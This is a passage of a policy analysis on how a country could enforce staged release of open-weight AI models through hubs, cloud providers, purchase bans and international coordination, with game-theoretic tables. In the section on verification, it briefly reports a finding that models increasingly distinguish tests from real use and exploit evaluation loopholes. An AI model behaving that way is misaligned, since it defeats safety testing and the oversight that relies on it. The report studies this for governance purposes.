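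The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report of 28 October relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* makes clear that the report relies on two unnamed people and that the inquiry may lead to nothing. Nvidia has said that Hugging Face would keep supporting a range of chip and cloud companies.

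The sale would probably make Hugging Face more responsive to Washington, since Nvidia needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell advanced chips to China. But Nvidia also profits when people run open models on its chips. According to MacCarthy, it helped lead a campaign against threatened restrictions on Chinese open models, which seems to be part of why the voluntary American review leaves open models out. In July, Nvidia, Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon and Google signed an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but opposes "premature restrictions", arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Country A would be asking many of the signatories to enforce the kind of restriction they had publicly opposed, so it would need a binding duty with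 penalties.

A mandate would be harder to enforce against ModelScope, which Alibaba runs from China. Chinese authorities can order removals directly. Other governments have some leverage over Alibaba because it sells cloud services abroad and has shares listed in New York. But if a foreign regulator demanded the removal of a Chinese laboratory's model and Beijing objected, Alibaba would probably side with Beijing. Country A could tell its internet providers to block ModelScope, but this would have the same weaknesses as a regional block on Hugging Face. If A got a model removed only from Hugging Face, many users would download it from ModelScope instead.

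File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent have no operator that a government could order to remove a file, and the file remains available as long as enough users keep sharing it. A government can prosecute people who share it and act against websites that list the links. Gorwa and Veale also describe Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer hub launched in 2023 that its makers designed to resist moderation. Few ordinary users would use such a service while Hugging Face was available, but a developer could publish there after a hub refused to host its model.

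### Why the largest models need a host

Possessing a file doesn't mean being able to run it. The memory needed for a model's weights is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with two trillion parameters therefore needs 2 terabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter and 1 terabyte at 4 bits. Developers often use 4 bits to save memory, though this loses some accuracy. Kimi K3's published weights average about 4.5 bits per parameter. A mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not the memory required, because the machine normally keeps every expert in memory in case it is needed for the next word.

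Nvidia's DGX B200 server has eight graphics processors (GPUs) with 1.44 terabytes of memory in total. Eight of the newer B300 GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes.

| Two-trillion-parameter model | Memory for weights | Eight B200s (1.44 TB) | Eight B300s (about 2.3 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per parameter | 2 TB | Does not fit | Fits, with about 0.3 TB left |
| 4 bits per parameter | 1 TB | Fits, with 0.44 TB left | Fits, with about 1.3 TB left |

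The model also needs some of the remaining memory for the text it is processing, and serving many users takes much more. One of these servers costs several hundred thousand dollars and can draw about 14 kilowatts. A top consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes, so holding even the 4-bit weights would take 32 of them. Most people who want to use a model this large will rent time on someone else's machines.

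That dependence weakens quickly for smaller models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed models on home computers, where no cloud company can see them. Users can also run a model too large for their GPU memory by keeping parts of it in slower memory, though the answers may come too slowly for much practical work. Control through cloud hosts is therefore strongest for the largest models, which are often the ones a staging mandate most needs to cover.

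### What a cloud company can check

Many cloud companies offer a catalogue of models that they run themselves, and charge customers for each request. They choose which models to include, so they know which one each customer is using. Country A could require them to check a public register of certificates before adding a model, and to remove any model that A's regulator listed as released too early. This would be about as easy to enforce as any other rule on a company with offices and customers in A.

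Customers can also rent bare machines and load whatever files they like, in which case the cloud company knows much less. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies act like banks under money-laundering rules. They would keep records, verify customers' identities and in some cases refuse service, for example by declining to deploy an unlicensed model. Heim and colleagues think billing and hardware data would probably let a cloud company tell whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computing that takes.

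Heim and colleagues don't think a cloud company can currently confirm more detailed facts, such as which data went into training, without access to the customer's code and files. It would need the same access to check whether a customer is running a particular set of weights. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. A customer might then show that its weights matched a certificate while keeping its data private. Until that works, A could require customers to declare which model they run and punish false declarations.

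Heim and colleagues designed their scheme mainly for very large jobs, which cost tens of millions of dollars or more and involve few customers. A small group using a two-trillion-parameter model may need to rent only one or two servers, and its rental would look like thousands of others. Applying the scheme to rentals that small would mean identifying far more customers and intruding much further on ordinary business.

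*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty controls on running models. The technology underlying fifteen of them is already in commercial use, but the favourable ratings assume a cooperative host and a user with low or medium capability. None is adequate against a host with the resources of a state. Controls that the platform applies from outside the model can survive fine-tuning, which can remove controls inside it. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven of the twenty agreed exactly on five. The ratings cover only the big commercial providers, not weights running on private machines.

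American and European cloud companies would probably count as cooperative in Ansari's sense even if they disliked the rule, because they have too much business at stake to ignore it. The assumption of cooperation is least safe for an offshore company that advertises that it asks no questions.

### Purchase bans

Governments can also restrict what their own agencies buy and use. The CHINA FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from American government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced it on 1 October as H.R. 10670 and that it went to the House oversight committee. The bill has not become law and will lapse in January with the other pending bills.

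The Act could also affect private customers, because a software company that sells them the same product it sells to agencies might remove a Chinese model entirely to avoid maintaining two versions. But private companies could still use the models, hubs could still distribute them, and the threat of losing government contracts would not deter attackers.

It also wouldn't enforce a release schedule, because it depends on who made a model. It would exclude a Chinese model that had gone through a year of staged testing, and allow an American one whose developer had published the weights on day 10. Country A could adapt the idea by refusing to buy software built on any model released before its certified date. Foreign developers who wanted their models in products sold to A's government would then have a commercial reason to wait. The main difficulty would be finding out which model a product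 contains, since a supplier can fine-tune a model and rename it.

### Fewer users or no access

MacCarthy wants the United States to outlaw models that fail a safety assessment, and he relies on hubs and clouds to make the ban work. He quotes Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun laws, and that governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some offenders escape. He argues that a ban would drive dangerous models underground and that ordinary companies would not follow them there.

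MacCarthy's reply is persuasive about the number of users. It is much weaker about whether anyone can get the weights at all. Suppose that 100 capable attackers look for a banned model, and that the controls stop each of them with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. On average only five succeed, which is a large reduction. But the chance that all 100 fail is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. At least one attacker almost certainly gets the file and can pass it on to the other 99.

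How much this matters depends on the harm. Fraud and fake sexual images do more damage as more people take part, so a 95% reduction would be well worth having. A biological weapon might need only one competent group, so Peng is closer to the truth there. The comparison with guns doesn't help much here, because someone has to make and deliver each additional gun, while copying a file takes almost no effort.

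MacCarthy's argument is stronger for clouds than for hubs. Attackers don't need a hub to get the weights, as the LLaMA torrent showed. But a poorly funded group with a stolen or smuggled two-terabyte file still has to find a machine to run it. If the main cloud companies refused, they would slow that group down, but they would have little effect on a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

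Gomes raises a different objection, that restrictions can move use to places where nobody monitors it. If people lose access to open models and have no supervised alternative, Gomes expects some of them to turn to unofficial tools or to providers outside Western regulation. The government would then see less of what they do, even if total use fell.

The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. In a 2025 Gartner survey that Gomes cites, 69% of 302 cyber-security leaders said that their organisations suspected or had evidence of employees using prohibited AI tools. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how much use the restrictions prevented, and neither example concerns weights that a hub had removed.

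Gomes also reports figures that partly support MacCarthy. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries have regions with GPUs. China and the United States have 49 of the 101 regions with GPUs. This limits the choice of offshore hosts for a very large model, but business could still move to the other 52 regions if their governments don't take part.

The objection is weaker against a staging mandate than against a permanent ban. Under country A's rule, lawful users have supervised access from the first day and eventually get the weights. Most companies could use the supervised version or wait, so they would have little reason to look for an illicit copy. Organisations that cannot send their data to the developer's servers, such as some hospitals, would have the strongest reason to look for one, and A could reduce it by letting approved hosts run the model in isolation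 for them during the wait.

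## Whether staging needs international coordination to bind

Country A can make a foreign model harder to use by pressuring hubs and cloud companies, but it can't make a foreign developer delay a release. Only the developer's own government can reliably do that. Gomes thinks restrictions in any single jurisdiction are unlikely to contain open weights. MacCarthy wants restrictions but still concludes that the answer to offshore supply is cooperation, particularly with China.

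The strict version of this view is that a national staging mandate delays public access to a capability only if every state hosting a comparable open-weight developer imposes a similar delay. That is too strong as worded, but it is nearly true when the delay is long.

### How much of the claim holds

The claim assumes that foreign models are comparable to the one A is holding back. Whether they are depends on the danger the mandate is meant to address, so a general ranking can mislead. Kimi K3 was one of the strongest open models of the summer, but it could not match the best American models at exploiting Chrome. If A had been staging a model as skilled at this as the best American ones, the release of Kimi K3 would not have undone the protection.

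Few countries can supply a model comparable to a leading one. Schwab and colleagues define a frontier developer by the compute threshold in California's SB 53, and published estimates put both Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below it. "Every state" may therefore mean only the United States and China when the staged model is at the frontier, and more countries when it is not.

The claim also assumes that the foreign weights arrive before the wait ends. With a lag of roughly three to eight months, they could easily arrive during a 180-day wait but would rarely do so during a 21-day one. A's mandate alone delays access by the wait or the lag, whichever is shorter, so the word "only" is wrong whenever there is any lag.

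Finally, the claim assumes that A can't restrict the use of foreign weights at home. Pressure on model hubs and cloud providers stops most users but not determined attackers, so the claim is more convincing for biological weapons than for fraud.

A short calculation shows how many states A would need. Suppose A's wait is S_A days, and a developer in country B would have comparable weights ready L_B days after A's developer. If B imposes a wait of S_B days, those weights appear on day L_B + S_B. With another supplier in country C, the public delay is

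D = min(S_A, L_B + S_B, L_C + S_C)

Suppose B's developer is 60 days behind A's, C's is 120 days behind, and any state that requires staged release sets the staging period at 180 days.

| States that stage | B's weights appear | C's weights appear | Public delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Day 60 | Day 120 | 60 days |
| A and B | Day 240 | Day 120 | 120 days |
| A, B and C | Day 240 | Day 300 | 180 days |

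B's agreement alone adds only 60 days, because C's developer then publishes first. A gets its full 180 days only if B and C both require a wait, but neither has to copy A's rule. If B required 120 days and C required 60, all three developers would publish on day 180. Governments might still find equal waits easier to negotiate, since unequal ones require them to agree on how far behind each developer is.

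### A game between two states

Two governments can both want a delay and still fail to get one. In an illustrative game, not taken from any published model, states A and B each host an open-weight developer, and both developers have equally capable models ready on the same day. Each government either stages the release or lets its developer publish immediately. If either developer publishes, everyone has the capability and neither state gets any protection.

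Let P be the value of the protection each state gets when both stage. Let g be what a state gains by publishing while the other waits, and l what a state loses by waiting while the other publishes. If both publish, each scores zero. In the table, g is 5, l is 3, and only P changes.

| What the two states do | Scores when P is 3 | Scores when P is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stage | A 3, B 3 | A 8, B 8 |
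| A stages, B publishes | A −3, B 5 | A −3, B 5 |
| A publishes, B stages | A 5, B −3 | A 5, B −3 |
| Both publish | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

When P is 3, A does better to publish, whatever B does. Publishing earns A 5 instead of 3 if B stages, and 0 instead of −3 if B publishes. B faces the same choice, so both publish and score 0, although each would have scored 3 if both had staged. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises to stage won't solve it because each state gains by breaking its promise.

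When P is 8, A wants to stage if B does, since 8 beats 5, and to publish if B publishes. This is an assurance game, in which each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other. If A thinks B will stage with probability q, staging is worth qP − (1 − q)l to A on average, and publishing is worth qg. A should stage when

q > l ÷ (P − g + l)

With these numbers the threshold is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, so A stages if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. A treaty without penalties could work here if each side believed the other's commitment.

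A sanction can turn the dilemma into an assurance game. When P is 3, a state gains 2 by publishing while the other stages, so an expected penalty above 2 removes the temptation. If other states catch only half of breaches, the penalty itself has to exceed 4.

Repetition can also help, because developers release new models several times a year and a state can answer one early release with another. Suppose each state values the next round's score at a fraction w of this round's, and one early release ends cooperation for good. When P is 3, staging every time scores 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w), while publishing early scores 5 once and nothing afterwards. Staging is worthwhile if w is at least 0.4. A government that thinks the current model will settle the competition would give the next round much less weight than that.

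### Exposure, commercial gain and verification

The game the United States and China are in depends largely on how exposed each feels to misuse of open models. American officials have named dangers that both countries share. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. China's commerce ministry has raised a similar concern about malicious code.

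But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also relays Bessent's view that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. A government that trusts its lead to protect it will see less value in a joint delay. A delay's value to China would also depend on whether Chinese defenders could use the American models during the wait, since without access they would have more time but nothing to prepare with.

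China seems to gain more than the United States from publishing immediately. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that open weights let Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence and have given Beijing influence over countries that build on them. Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by Japan's government and the country's largest model when it came out in March, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. American developers earn most of their money from closed models, so Washington would give up less by delaying open ones.

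If one state gains more from publishing than the other, the two may fail to agree even when one is willing to stage. Suppose P is 3 for both states, but the gain from publishing is 1 for the United States and 5 for China. The United States would stage whenever it expected China to, but China would publish anyway. To change that, the United States would have to offer China something worth more than 2 or threaten it with a loss greater than 2.

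A release schedule is easier to verify than most arms control agreements. Anyone can see an open release, and the hub hosting the model records when its page opened. A state could still let favoured companies have the weights privately, or approve an upload and then blame it on a leak. But publishing the weights openly is the most damaging breach and the hardest to hide.

An evidence test is much harder to check than a calendar. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release. A foreign government would have to trust the other regulator's skill as well as its honesty. This gives states a reason to start with a shared calendar.

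### Four ways to coordinate

Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the cost of fragmented rules, and expect some to form clubs with countries that share their interests. They also expect differing interests and high stakes to push states towards isolation. The options below require very different amounts of trust and commitment.

| Form | Who has to join | How others detect a breach | What happens to a state that stays out |
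|---|---|---|---|
| Common thresholds | States with developers near the threshold | Checking released weights and training records | Nothing, and its developers may win users |
| Mutual recognition of reviews | States with capable reviewers | Joint tests and occasional repeat reviews | Its developers need a separate review in each member state |
| Certification tied to market access | Enough large markets to make exclusion hurt | Inspecting how a state oversees its developers | Members restrict its AI products and perhaps its supply of chips |
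| Export-control group | The main suppliers of the controlled item | Comparing licence records and intelligence | Its companies may need licences to buy from members |

With common thresholds, each jurisdiction would keep its own law but apply it to the same models. The thresholds currently differ. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations meets the EU's threshold but falls below California's, which is 10²⁶, and China's draft also uses parameter counts and rankings.

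Two states that adopt the same training-compute threshold could still both miss a dangerous model. Ansari notes that a capability normally requiring 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model does much more computation when it answers. A threshold based on capability would work better, but the states would then have to agree on how to test for it.

Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts another's review in place of its own. If three countries each required a 60-day review, one after another, a developer would wait 180 days without mutual recognition and 60 with it. Ansari thinks no single jurisdiction can build the shared certification authorities that mutual recognition requires.

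Such trust has failed in aviation. European regulators had relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, they carried out their own review before letting the aircraft fly again. In AI, developers could also send every model to the most lenient reviewer in the group, which would recreate jurisdictional arbitrage among its members. There are also few reviews to recognise so far. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their twenty jurisdictions lacks the power to act on its findings.

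*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger arrangement, in which an international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies, by checking that each state enforces agreed standards on its own developers. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also withhold inputs such as specialised chips. The proposal borrows from international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. It covers civilian AI in general, so it would enforce staged release only if that were one of the agreed standards.

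A's import ban could affect a developer such as Moonshot even if it has nothing in A worth seizing. Other Chinese companies sell a great deal there, so if the ban covered all of them, Beijing would have a reason to make Moonshot wait. In the game, the ban adds a penalty for publishing early.

The threat of exclusion works only if the market is large. A's market alone may be too small, and China could retaliate against any country that excluded its goods. MacCarthy suggests that the United States make compliance with its safety rules a condition of market access for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. He argues that exempting open models from review removes an incentive for China to cooperate.

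Members would also have to find out which products contain uncertified models. People discovered Rakuten's use of DeepSeek by inspecting the model's configuration files, but a supplier that wanted to hide a model's origin could make that much harder. Certification would also be awkward for countries such as Japan and Singapore, because excluding Chinese AI could mean excluding models that their own public programmes had paid for.

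The closest model for coordinated export controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 member states, including Russia but not China. Members agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and each member then decides on licences under its own law. Members share information about sales and refusals, but none can veto another's exports.

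A Wassenaar-style group without China would exclude the main source of open weights. It could coordinate controls on the chips that Chinese developers need, which might lengthen the lag, but it couldn't set their release dates. Wassenaar exempts software in the public domain, much as American and Chinese rules do, so its members would have to change that exemption before a control could delay an upload.

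Its record on software is not encouraging either. In 2013 members added controls on tools for breaking into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording would also cover ordinary sharing of information about software flaws, and members narrowed it in 2017. The United States published its own version in 2021, eight years after the controls were added, and an AI developer can release several generations of models in that time.

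Gomes prefers a body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with checks built into AI chips. Weights could then circulate widely while the hardware verified how people used them. Gomes cites Epoch AI figures that give the United States about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, so the scheme would cover most of that computing power with only those two countries. But older chips without the checks would stay in use for years. The scheme would also replace staged release rather than enforce it.

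### What exists in December 2026

The United States and China held their first AI talks in September, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical apart from the American preference for the term "super intelligence", and neither mentions the release of models.

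In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such exchanges could eventually help each side trust the other's reviews, but they would not oblige anyone to delay a release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. An unwritten promise like this would do little to support staged release if the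 two states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next session of the US–China AI dialogue. The dialogue doesn't cover the release of model weights, unless that session went well beyond what officials had announced. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Outside experts expected little more than a system for incident reports. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

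An alert sent after a dangerous model is online comes too late to stage the model's release. In a November column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri called the incident channel a good first step but wrote that it works only once something has gone wrong. He wrote that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

The World AI Cooperation Organization has more members but a different purpose. Homeland Security News Wire reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, and describes it as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad. That purpose is closer to promoting open weights than delaying them, and the report mentions no power over release dates. It also notes that an institution that can distribute a resource can ration it. Beijing could in theory use the organisation to set terms for access to Chinese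 models. China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them, which may matter more for staged release.

Ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, launched the network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members develop and compare testing methods, work that mutual recognition would need. But the network cannot order a developer to delay a release, and it does not include China, the country whose models matter most here.

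China takes part in the *International AI Safety Report*, which lists it among the countries and organisations that nominated members of the advisory panel. The United States is not on that list. The report gives governments common evidence to argue from but recommends no policies.

### The case for acting alone

Country A has good reasons not to wait for any of this. As long as the leading developers are few and well ahead, a short national review works without foreign help. A 30-day review ends before a developer four months behind can release a comparable model, so a joint delay would add nothing. Coordination matters only when A wants more time than that lag provides, or when its own model is behind the frontier.

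One state's rule can also prompt others to act. In the assurance game, A can announce that it will stage and let B respond. B then scores 8 by staging and 5 by publishing, so it stages, and the two states get the best outcome without a treaty. In a prisoner's dilemma, B publishes and A is left at a disadvantage. The case for leading by example therefore depends on how much B fears misuse.

There is some evidence that staging spreads informally. Mistral and Z.ai both staged recent releases voluntarily, though only for a few weeks. Schwab and colleagues cite Hodes's argument that the most likely route to coordination is "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared standards that the market expects. They also note that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on model providers in their sample. But neither country hosts a frontier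 developer, so their rules would not slow the supply of weights.

International agreement could take years. According to a Chatham House study that Schwab and colleagues cite, rivalry between states, private control of data on what models can do, and weak institutions all block global coordination, and real progress is likely only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said September's limited results might be close to the most that the current relationship between Washington and Beijing could support, VOA reported. Schwab and colleagues conclude that countries can close gaps in their own laws before they agree on which capabilities to prohibit.

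Governments also dislike giving up control. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He said the same week that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which cites Fox News. China wants the United Nations to have the central role. Both governments would have to accept the form of an agreement, and each would then need the other's consent to change it.

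Countries outside the negotiations would lose more control. Gomes argues that states without the chips to train their own models depend on open weights for any AI capacity they control. If Washington and Beijing agreed to a 180-day wait, a ministry in Brazil or Kenya would also have to wait, or send its data to a foreign company's API, even though its government had no part in the decision.

A common rule would also prevent countries from testing different waiting periods. Nobody yet knows whether 21, 60 or 180 days gives defenders enough time. If countries tried different periods, researchers could compare how many flaws defenders repaired before the weights came out, although the comparison would be imperfect because weights released in the country with the shortest wait would affect every country. A badly designed common rule would cause the same problem everywhere at once.

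The commercial objection is that restrictions at home let foreign models take the market. Microsoft's industry letter, which Mistral signed, warned that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Customers who adopt a Chinese model while A waits may not come back, because they will have built products around it. In the game, this raises l, the loss from waiting alone. If l were 12 instead of 3, then even with P at 8, A would stage only if it were more than 80% sure that B would too.

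This is a strong argument against A imposing a long wait alone, but it doesn't settle the case against short ones. Japanese and Singaporean developers chose Chinese foundations without any staging mandate, so a few weeks' delay would probably have changed little. The objection also gives A's developers a reason to support coordination, since they lose least when their rivals wait too. MacCarthy's condition on market access would protect them inside A, where foreign models would face the same rule. In every other country, foreign developers could still sign up customers while A's developers waited.
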